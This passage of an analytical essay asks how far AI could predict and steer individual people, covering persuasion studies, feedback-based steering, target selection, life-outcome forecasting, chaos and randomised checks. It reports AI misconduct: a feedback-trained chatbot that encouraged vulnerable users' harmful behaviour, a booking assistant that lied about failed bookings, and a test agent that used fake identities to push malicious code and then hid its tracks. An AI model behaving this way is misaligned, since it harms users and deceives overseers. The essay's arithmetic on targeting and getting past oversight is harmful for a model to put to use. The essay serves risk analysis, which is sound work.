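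The groups of people susceptible to each skill probably overlap in part. Ebbes and colleagues found large, lasting differences in how much customers responded to offers in general, which suggests that people susceptible to one skill are more likely to be susceptible to others. An AI with all 20 skills would also need to work out which one to use on each person, or have enough time to try several.

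### Acting against one's own interest

The most specific prediction of a limit is in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict there that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think success depends heavily on chance, which limits how well anyone can do, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit.

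They also criticised existing tests of AI persuasion for requiring too little of participants. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they might give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. The same criticism applies to the 2026 experiments, in which participants changed their opinions on policy or gave away part of £1. The results of those experiments therefore don't refute the prediction.

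These results do weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which is that AI far surpasses humans at chess because chess rewards speed, and that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. Speed seems to have been the main reason AI won in text conversations about policy, and elite debaters also fell well short of the best possible performance there. Humans could still be near the limit at persuading people to act against their own interests, but anyone who thinks so now needs to explain why that kind of persuasion is different. Mercier's account offers one possible reason.

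It also remains unclear how AI compares with teams of humans. The experiments prevented human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A team of canvassers with a library of prepared answers could send far more claims per minute, and might close much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor say their prediction needs care to make precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. It is therefore unclear whether an AI that wins because it never gets tired of talking would count as a counterexample.

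Self-interest may protect people less than it seems to. A fraudster doesn't have to overcome it, because someone who puts their savings into a fake investment believes they are about to make money. The finding that people accepted false claims about as readily as true ones is therefore some evidence that people can be talked into acting against their own interests. It is weak evidence, because the participants risked almost nothing by chatting about policy for £12 an hour, and someone about to invest their savings has a much stronger reason to check.

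Most people ignore fraudsters, but fraudsters still take large sums from those who respond. An AI only slightly better at fraud than a skilled human could therefore do great harm by talking to thousands of people at once.

Fraudsters who pose as romantic partners often spend weeks or months gaining a victim's trust before they ask for money. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were strangers who had a quarter of an hour, and the researchers note that AI's advantage might not hold against someone the person already knows and trusts. But many people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and they could come to trust it. Doctors and journalists have described users who developed delusions over long series of conversations with chatbots, and in some cases gave up jobs or relationships, although nobody had designed the systems to cause this. We can't tell from these reports how common this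 is, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Researchers would have to follow a large group of ordinary users to find out what months of contact can do, and compare them with similar people assigned at random to use a chatbot less.

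## Can an AI steer a person whose responses it cannot predict?

Tom's nephew got the car by adjusting to Tom's reactions rather than predicting them. An AI that could do the same with most people would have far more power over them than we would guess from how poorly digital twins predict individual answers.

### Why control can need less than prediction

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that if the brain amplifies tiny disturbances, parts of human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control over someone harder even for a superintelligence. A reader of the post replied that people cope with unpredictable weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Similarly, an expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in ten seconds, but she keeps it where her flippers can still control it.

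Suppose an AI wants to raise Ann's support for the bus lane from 40 to 80 with 20 messages. Each message moves her by the intended amount plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the AI writes all 20 messages in advance, the errors pile up, and the error in her final support has a standard deviation of 5 × √20, or 22 points. Now suppose the AI checks her support after each message and adjusts the next one. If her support before the last message is x, the AI aims that message at the remaining gap, 80 − x. With an error of e, she ends up at

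*x + (80 − x) + e = 80 + e*

Only the 5-point error from the last message remains. The AI is no better at predicting her reaction to any one message than before.

Another reader objected that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it, which is partly right. The AI in the example has to know which way a message will push Ann, at least on average. A thermostat works without a weather forecast, but only because its designer knew that heating warms a room. Steering therefore requires a rough forecast of the next step, not the accurate forecast of every step that a fixed plan needs. Rough forecasts about people are often easy. Tom's nephew could assume that offering to fill the tank would make lending the car more attractive, as it would for almost any owner.

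The AI also needs strong enough messages. If its best message moves Ann by only one point and her doubts return overnight, no amount of checking will get her to 80.

### How people differ from pinballs and chess opponents

Stockfish's win is predictable partly because its human opponent has to answer every move, can't hide the board from it and can't ask for help. People are much freer than that in ordinary life.

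Ann can stop replying, which leaves the AI with no feedback and no further chance to correct its errors. One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested that if an AI needed constant contact to keep influencing someone, a nature retreat would be enough to clear that person's mind. A retreat would not undo what the person had already done, such as transferring their savings.

Ann can also hide what she thinks. She might say she is convinced to end the conversation, and the AI would then correct for the wrong error. If the AI's estimates of her support have an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the final error rises from 5 points to √(5² + 10²), or about 11. This is still half the error of the plan written in advance, but an AI that can't tell polite agreement from real agreement loses much of the benefit of feedback.

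Other people can also intervene. The same reader pointed out that someone who gets feedback faster than an intruder can cancel the intruder's influence with much less intelligence. Ann's husband sees her every day, and he doesn't need to be an expert in psychology to ask why she is emptying their account. This is like letting the losing player in a chess game consult a friend who can take back moves.

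Finally, unlike a pinball, a person can realize that someone is steering them. A person who notices one trick may resist the next, even if it would otherwise have worked.

### What another try is worth

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at each. If it gets one try at each step, the whole plan has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of succeeding. If it gets up to three independent tries, a step fails only when all three do, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The plan then has a 99.75% chance of succeeding.

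More tries can even make up for weak persuasion. An AI that succeeds on half its tries would complete all 20 steps about one time in a million if it had one try per step. With up to ten tries per step, it would complete them all 98% of the time.

These figures assume that failure costs nothing. The next table assumes instead that a failed try sometimes alerts the person, who then refuses everything.

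| Chance that a failed try ends the plan | 95% success per try, up to 3 tries | 50% success per try, up to 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.75% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 15% |
| 1 in 2 | 59% | 0.03% |
| Always | 36% | 0.0001% |

Allowing more tries would hardly change the lower rows. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failure raises the alarm with probability a, the chance of succeeding before the alarm goes off is

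*p / (p + (1 − p) × a)*

even with unlimited tries. Failures that nobody notices change nothing, so all that matters is whether a success or an alarm comes first. With p at 95% and a at one half, the chance per step is 97.4%, almost exactly what three tries give.

Suspicion hurts weaker persuaders most because they fail more often. Prediction therefore matters again when failure is risky, since an AI with better forecasts can avoid the attempts that would give it away. Those forecasts are more useful to a stranger asking an accountant to move money, who may not get a second attempt, than to a chatbot whose suggestions people routinely ignore, which can fail many times.

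The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose that of the five failures per hundred first tries, four happen because nothing the AI could say would work on this person, and one is bad luck. More tries can fix only the bad luck, so each step succeeds at most 96% of the time, and the 20-step plan at most 0.96²⁰, or 44%, of the time. Tom's neighbour asked four times and got the same answer, whereas his nephew changed the offer each time.

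### Choosing whom to approach

A manipulator that doesn't need help from a particular person can try different people instead. If 1% of people would comply with a request, the chance that at least one of 300 strangers would comply is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If a share p would comply, reaching the same probability takes about 3/p people, so a request that only one person in 1,000 would comply with takes about 3,000 approaches.

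The people who refuse may report the attempt. Suppose each refusal has a 1% chance of exposing the whole scheme. By the formula above, with p and a both at 1%, the AI has only a 50% chance of finding a helper before someone exposes the scheme.

Prediction can improve these odds a good deal. In the earlier example, one in eight people listed by a model with an AUROC of 90% would agree to a reckless request. With a long enough list, an AI would need to approach about 23 people instead of 300, and its chance of finding a helper before being exposed would rise from 50% to 93%.

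Criminals already defraud people without a method that works on everyone. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders to describe romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters build an online relationship and then persuade the victim to make fake investments. The fraudsters look for people with money who seem lonely, responsive and unsceptical, and they drop those who reply rarely or keep raising doubts.

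The objection from human differences fails when an AI can approach many people and needs only one of them to agree. When people vary widely, someone is more likely to agree to almost any given request. But the objection holds when the plan depends on one particular person. If the only official who can approve a payment has a 1% chance of complying, approaching 299 other people doesn't help unless one of them can influence her.

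If an AI asked 20 employees to open a system, and each had an independent 1% chance of agreeing, at least one would agree about 18% of the time. If two particular employees both had to agree, the AI would succeed once in 10,000 times. Requiring a second signature therefore makes it much harder for a manipulator to benefit from choosing its targets. The protection would be weaker if both employees relied on the same AI for advice, because their chances of agreeing would no longer be independent.

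### Programs that learned to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could learn to steer people's choices in simple games. In one game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to estimate a player's next choice. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained a second program, the adversary, to make it choose one particular square.

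The adversary decided before each choice which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It got around this rule by placing rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time. They would have chosen it about half the time if they had treated the squares equally. The first network updated its estimates from each player's choices throughout the game, so the adversary combined a general model of human players with feedback from the individual.

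If a player has a 70% chance of picking the target on every turn, any single choice is quite uncertain, but the player is almost certain to pick the target on more than half of 100 turns. In this sense the program could control the total without controlling, or even confidently predicting, each choice.

Feedback alone was still a poor substitute for knowing how people tend to learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard mathematical learning rule instead of human data. When they tested it against their simulated human player, the player made the target choice only 58% of the time.

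Their second game used no feedback. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary chose only the order of the shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game was closer to fraud. A player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the program. The researchers tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once it had built trust, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a program that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to make the two sides' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them, so the same method can also make outcomes fairer.

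All these players had agreed to finish the game, and the adversary controlled every reward or shape they saw. Neither is true of ordinary life, though an app that decides what its users see next comes closer to these conditions than a stranger sending emails does.

### Reading the body during a conversation

A chatbot normally sees only what a person types. *Sensed but Not Told* tested the effect of also giving it signals that people don't choose to send. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. Each participant had four conversations, and the model received these measurements in two of them.

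Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. On average, sensing added 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18. Even so, the estimate is far higher than the 0.4 percentage points that tailoring added in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. One possible reason is that a pulse may reveal how someone is reacting now, whereas a profile describes what they are usually like.

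It isn't clear that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. Perhaps people found this more assertive style more convincing. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would help settle this.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but how far their opinions moved did not detectably change. Since everyone was told at the same point, the ratings could also have fallen because participants had already had two conversations.

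### Learning whom to manipulate

A developer could accidentally create a manipulative AI by training a chatbot to please its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users talked to it about temptations such as drug use. Most users approved of sound advice, but 2% approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

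The model learned to distinguish susceptible users from everyone else. It encouraged the susceptible users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the most approval. On a service with ten million users, 2% would be 200,000 people.

Attempts to prevent this sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove these conversations from the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

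The users in these experiments were language models playing assigned roles, and their backgrounds contained hints about whether they were susceptible. Real people may be harder to sort. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten steps did not make the models noticeably more harmful, apparently because the training became unstable. So the experiments support the idea that an AI can learn from feedback whom to target, but not that it can learn to manipulate one person over months.

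### Steering over days and weeks

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes an experiment in which 22 people chatted for seven days with two partners they believed to be human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each day the agent received a summary of the earlier conversations, and when someone went quiet, a language model assessed whether they would welcome another message. The agent could therefore adjust to each person without forecasting the whole week.

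On the last day, both partners asked each participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants installed it for the AI and four for the human. Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. These numbers are small, and the two partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, so the AI's request may have been easier to accept. The study also required participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so they could not simply ignore them, which is the most obvious defence against a stranger.

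Having more information about a person doesn't always help an AI influence them at first. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people were less inclined to take advice from a personalised chatbot than from an ordinary one in their first session. Over later sessions, they became slightly more likely to take advice from every version, and one personalised version partly closed the gap with the ordinary one. Familiarity seems to have helped the ordinary chatbot too, as we would expect if people gradually come to trust whatever they keep using.

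A plan with many steps also needs the effects of its early steps to last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a short conversation shifted people's moral judgements in the direction the chatbot argued for, and that the shift was still there two weeks later. A manipulator that returned within that time could build on the first change.

Actions can change without a matching change in stated intentions. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people who used a chatbot as an exercise coach reported more steps as the study went on, while their intention to follow its advice showed no reliable change. This doesn't establish that the chatbot made them walk more, because they may have been motivated when they signed up, or the less active ones may have stopped reporting. If the pattern is real, though, a manipulator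 that checked only people's stated intentions would miss some of the changes it caused.

Evidence on whether months of use weaken people's independence is less clear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them at follow-up. They may have become attached, or they may have liked chatbots more to begin with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kinds of chatbot and conversation people were assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes. Heavier users did worse, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so we can't tell whether the use harmed them.

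### What suspicion does in practice

The retry calculation depends heavily on how often a failed attempt alerts the target. In the seven-day experiment, mistakes rarely did lasting damage. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted excuses such as forgetfulness. One participant asked whether their partner was using AI to write his replies and believed the denial. Nearly everyone who voiced doubts decided that the partner was human after all.

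Those participants had little reason to investigate, since nobody had asked them for anything valuable. The outcome can differ when somebody checks, as in a case from July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused.

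SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student had intervened first by warning the maintainer about the code. He began to doubt his own judgement when two accounts, both run by the agent, disagreed with him. He then tested the code separately and confirmed that it was malicious. The second account had seemed to confirm the first independently, but the deception failed because the student's test gave him evidence the agent didn't control.

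After the challenge, the agent persisted, editing its earlier activity to look harmless and considering a new identity, but by then the maintainer had good reason to distrust any account making the same request. This was one incident under unusual test conditions, and AISI says it is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The student could intervene because the maintainer discussed the code in public, whereas someone confiding in a chatbot in private has no bystander to step in.

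## Which limits on prediction would remain for a superintelligence?

A manipulator that can't risk a failed attempt needs good forecasts, and current systems make poor ones. Sceptics think even a superintelligence would struggle to predict people, because the information it needs may be missing, lives may depend too much on luck, brains may be chaotic, and people can defy predictions about themselves. Greater intelligence would overcome only some of these obstacles.

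### Two people with the same record

Suppose Ann and her neighbour Dana have identical records, down to the last purchase and message. Both read the safety leaflet. Afterwards Ann rates her support for the bus lane at 70 and Dana rates hers at 30. A program with only the records has no basis for giving them different forecasts. Its best forecast for both is 50, which is wrong by 20 points each time.

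Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a forecaster's error into two parts:

*expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error*

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people with the same record. Learning error is the squared distance between the forecast and those people's average outcome. If a program forecast 60 for both women, it would miss Ann by 10 points and Dana by 30, for an average squared error of (100 + 900)/2, or 500. The irreducible error is 400, because each woman is 20 points from their average, and the learning error is 100, because the forecast is 10 points from that average.

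A more intelligent forecaster could eliminate the learning error but not the rest. The data processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this point. If a forecaster knows a person only through a record, no analysis of that record can yield more information about the person's response than the record contains. A superintelligence might learn far more from a browsing history than a random forest does, but only if the history contains that information.

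Irreducible error is defined relative to a given record, so adding information to the record can reduce it. If someone asks Dana about the bus lane and learns that her shop would lose its parking spaces, her record no longer matches Ann's, and a forecaster can predict different answers for them. Most programs in prediction studies can use only the data researchers collected, but an AI that talks to people can ask them for more information.

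Irreducible error limits forecasts the same way the reliability ceiling does. To be wrong about only one person in twenty, a forecaster needs a record that leaves at most about 2% of the variation in people's responses unexplained.

Researchers can't measure irreducible error directly in rich data, because no two people have identical records. The data set that Lundberg and colleagues studied contained 12,942 pieces of information about each child. Even if each piece could take only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the people who have ever lived. So researchers have to estimate the limit indirectly, for example by seeing whether better methods keep improving the forecasts.

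### Predicting lives six years ahead

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known test of how well rich data predict individual lives. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age 9, to predict six outcomes at age 15. These included the child's school grades and the family's material hardship.

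The best forecasts of grades explained 19% of the variation (an R² of 0.19). That is a correlation of about 0.44, enough to put 64% of children on the correct side of the median. The best entries were only modestly better than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best program had predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. During the term whose grades the program was predicting, he worked in the basement and played video games. The program had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

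No analysis of data from before Charles turned 10 could have revealed which room he would study in years later. Other surprises came from gaps in the data. One girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young, which no survey question covered. Another girl, Hennessey, had told the researchers at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. This gave little idea of how bad things were. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police.

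An AI that had talked to Lola and Hennessey as children could have learned these things. But we can't tell from the interviews how much of the overall error such facts explain. Almost everyone's life contains some event that seems, in hindsight, to account for their grades, and other children with helpful neighbours may have done badly. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of missing questions that they thought would have made the forecasts much better.

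Other life outcomes in the same study were also hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether grades were an unusual case by predicting 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, a correlation of about 0.17. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen method did no better than predicting the average for everybody.

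The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly, such as height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. Even for these, complex methods added little. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and how tall the child had been for their age at 9 did nearly as well as the best of the thousands of models.

The data may still contain more predictive information than these methods found. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the families (2,121), and standard methods that have to learn everything about human lives from those families. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a model with 1,000 variables, each of which can interact with any other, has 500,500 quantities to estimate. A superintelligence would already know a great deal about families, so it would not need to estimate all of these quantities from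 the data. The poor results could therefore reflect a lot of learning error.

### Would a whole country's records be enough?

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues were more optimistic in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). They had day-by-day records of work, income and hospital visits for the population of Denmark. Their model, life2vec, learned how events in a life tend to follow one another, much as a language model learns which words go together. They then trained it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

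Savcisens and colleagues say that such detailed data give a "different picture of individual-level predictability". Their model, life2vec, beat older methods at predicting deaths by 11%, but its score was 0.41 on a measure where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also predicted people's answers to ten questions about extraversion, and after correcting for chance, its agreement with their actual answers was below 0.25 on every question. The researchers also examined people who had died despite appearing to be at very low risk, and the five clearest cases were two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack. A medical scan might have given warning of some of these deaths, but employment and hospital records did not.

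Deaths at these ages are also rare, so a program that predicted survival for everybody would nearly always be right. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, digital health researcher Christina Silcox said of life2vec's individual forecasts, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this."

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Dutch competition that tested similar methods on a more common event. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child in the next three years. Some used official registers covering about six million people, and others used a survey with far fewer participants but more personal questions.

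The best forecasts from the registers came from a set of decision trees and had an F1 score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on life histories both scored 0.57. The best survey forecasts scored 0.76. They identified 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of the people they picked out did have one.

Data on more people would probably not have helped much, since the register forecasts improved little once the program had learned from about 100,000 people. Very different methods also made many of the same mistakes, and the five best register models all failed to identify the same 21% of the people who had a child. This suggests that the records lacked the necessary information, though a superintelligence might find a pattern that all five models missed.

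Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance, which studies of this kind can rarely do. They simulated a population in which age, having a partner and wanting a child determined everything except the biology of conception and pregnancy. Suppose a couple has a 10% chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby within three years, they need to conceive in roughly the first 27 months. About 6% of these couples (0.9²⁷) would fail by bad luck alone. Miscarriages and contraceptive failures add more uncertainty.

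In the simulation, a forecaster who knew everything relevant except how chance events in conception and pregnancy would turn out scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. This luck therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The rest could come from missing data, poor methods or other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Some of what Sivak and colleagues count as luck may be predictable in principle, for example from a couple's genes.

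People's stated intentions were the most useful information. A simple model that used only their stated plans for having children scored 0.64 on the survey task. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.59 from the registers, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors. A chatbot can ask people about their plans, and their answers can reveal more than decades of official records.

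Language models may still get more out of life histories than older methods do. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. People's own writing can help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by British people born in 1958. Both results suggest that earlier forecasts had some learning error that could be removed, but beating an older method doesn't show how close the new one is to the limit of what can be predicted.

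### Why a reply differs from a life

A manipulator usually wants to know what Ann will do in the next few minutes, not her grades in six years. Some of the events that caused errors in the Challenge's forecasts, such as Charles's term in the basement, happened after the data ended. An AI that is talking to Ann has much more recent information, and little can happen between its message and her reply. Lundberg and colleagues say their pessimism probably doesn't apply when the gap between data and outcome is very short, such as a single day.

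In other ways, a reply is harder to predict, because it is a single act rather than an average like a child's grades. Similarly, Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for scores that combined several questions and 0.02 for their other outcomes. Forecasters can also often use an earlier value of the same outcome, such as a person's earlier height, but Ann has no earlier response to a message she has never seen.

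So the Challenge is weak evidence about a single conversation but much better evidence about long-term plans. If an AI needs Ann to be in a particular job, and on bad terms with her brother, two years from now, it faces the same problem as the 160 teams. Unlike the teams, it could intervene along the way by recommending the job or stirring up a quarrel, but other events would still interfere.

### Chaos

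One plausible explanation for the Challenge's results, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory to make a more precise argument of this kind.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's picture of the system is slightly wrong at the start, the error after a time t is the initial error multiplied by e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time

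*T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)*

A forecast's length grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it only a little. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, which is the time the error takes to double about ten times. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only twice as much.

Weather is the standard example of a limit on prediction. Detailed forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from local historical averages. A superintelligence could build better instruments and push this limit back, but not indefinitely. Heat and quantum effects make the exact motion of atoms unknowable in practice or in principle, so there will always be some error in the initial measurements.

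If brains are chaotic like the weather, small measurement errors would grow quickly and could severely limit prediction. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites an experiment on connected guinea pig neurons in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of human brains during epileptic seizures, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At those rates, measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by less than a tenth of a second for the neurons and by 3 to 5 seconds for the seizures.

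But a seizure isn't normal brain activity, and researchers disagree about whether recordings of healthy brains show chaos or just noise. Most of the evidence AI Impacts cites on single neurons comes from animals such as squid, sea slugs and lobsters. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which chaos could help the brain estimate probabilities. If that is right, chaos may be part of ordinary thinking, but a computational analysis doesn't show that real brains work this way.

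AI Impacts also notes that chaotic and orderly behaviour can occur at every scale, from molecules to societies, and that a system can switch between them. In one set of experiments, activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell was chaotic until the rabbit encountered a smell it had learned, then settled into a regular pattern. If human brains do something similar with words, a familiar request could briefly make a person more predictable.

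AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control the dynamics of a human brain. This may well be true, but a manipulator only needs to know whether Ann will open the door, not what each of her neurons will do. Many different patterns of activity in her brain could lead to the same decision, just as a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Tom refused his neighbour's request for the car four times, presumably with his brain in a different state each time. AI Impacts also calls it "clearly false" that all human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run.

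Chaos should matter most when a decision is close. Suppose Ann agrees to a request whenever her willingness is above 50, and unpredictable activity in her brain makes her willingness vary around its usual level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If her usual level is 65, she will agree 99.9% of the time, and any forecaster who knows that level can safely predict that she will agree. If it is 51, she will agree 58% of the time, and no forecaster can be right more often than that.

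A persuader can make a close decision less close. If a better offer raises Ann's usual willingness from 51 to 60, she will agree 98% of the time. The AI can't predict her brain any better than before, but the unpredictable part now rarely changes her decision. The AI needs a strong enough offer to do this, which is a limit on persuasion rather than prediction.

Conversations may amplify small differences as well. If Ann's phone interrupts her, she might come back with a new objection, and the next hour could go differently. None of the doubling times that AI Impacts cites come from conversations, so we can't calculate how far ahead an AI could forecast one. But the AI can adjust its approach after each reply, so to steer the conversation it needs only a rough forecast that holds until its next adjustment.

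### Can people defy a prediction?

Even a superintelligence can't announce a correct forecast of someone's choice if that person cares more about proving it wrong than about what they choose. If an AI tells such a person, Ann, that she will order tea, she can order coffee. If it announces coffee instead, she can order tea.

With groups, however, some public predictions can come true even though people react to them, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose a council forecasts how many residents will come to a meeting about the bus lane, and people tend to stay away if they expect a crowd. If the council announces that p% will come, (80 − 0.6p)% do. A forecast of 80% would bring in only 32%, and a forecast of 30% would bring in 62%, but a forecast of 50% would be correct.

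A forecast like this always exists if small changes in the announced figure cause only small changes in turnout. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. Ann's choice of drink doesn't meet the condition, because she switches completely from one drink to the other.

The forecaster could announce a probability instead. If it announces that Ann will choose tea with probability p, and she responds by choosing tea with probability 1 − p, the forecast is correct only when p is one half, which is no better than a guess.

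A manipulator can keep its forecast secret so that the person can't deliberately defy it. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that secrecy might not be enough, because a person determined to be unpredictable, with the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor, could work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that the predictor and the person can't both have enough time, since each has to finish working out what the other will conclude. Even if Scriven was right, a person couldn't use this defence against a superintelligence, because they couldn't reason as well as it does.

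Ann might still suspect manipulation and refuse on principle. This is a useful defence, but it doesn't make her unpredictable. An AI that knows she turns down anything that looks like flattery can predict her refusal and try something else.

### Choosing at random

Randomising limits prediction even if the forecaster doesn't reveal its forecast. If Ann lets a fair coin decide between tea and coffee, nobody can predict her choice more than half the time before she tosses it. A machine with a good enough camera might predict the result once the coin is in the air, but Ann could instead use a device based on radioactive decay, which is random according to standard quantum mechanics. She needs a coin or some other device because people who make up random sequences in their heads tend to alternate too often, and a program can learn to exploit this.

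Few decisions are suitable for randomising. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to send their savings to a stranger has a 50% chance of losing them, which is much worse than refusing. Randomising makes sense when the options are about equally good and the danger is that someone could predict the choice.

Random security checks are a good example. Suppose a company's staff investigate one payment in five, chosen by a random device. A superintelligence that has persuaded an accountant to make ten fraudulent payments may know this rule, but it can't know which payments the staff will investigate. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A more intelligent AI would not change this figure unless it found a way to tamper with the device or persuade the staff to ignore what they found.

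### Which limits would give way?

The table sorts these limits by what they apply to. It includes the weaknesses that researchers have found in digital twins.

| Applies to | Limit | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Any predictor | Atomic-scale uncertainty, wherever chaos amplifies it into behaviour | Nothing, though a persuader can make a decision less close |
| Any predictor | Choices that a person leaves to a random device | Nothing, until the device gives its result |
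| Any predictor that announces its forecast | A person's determination to prove it wrong | Keeping the forecast secret |
| A given data set | Facts that nobody recorded, or recorded only roughly | Asking or watching the person |
| A given data set | Events after the record ends | Newer data, or a shorter forecast |
| Present models | Too few examples to learn from | More examples, or better general knowledge about people |
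| Present models | Stereotyped or overly rational imitations of people | Better training |

Much of the error in current forecasts seems to come from the data and the models. In survey forecasts, a small model trained on other people's answers beat a much stronger one, so better training could have removed some of the stronger model's error. In the Dutch competition, even the best forecasts were much less accurate than luck in conception and pregnancy would allow.

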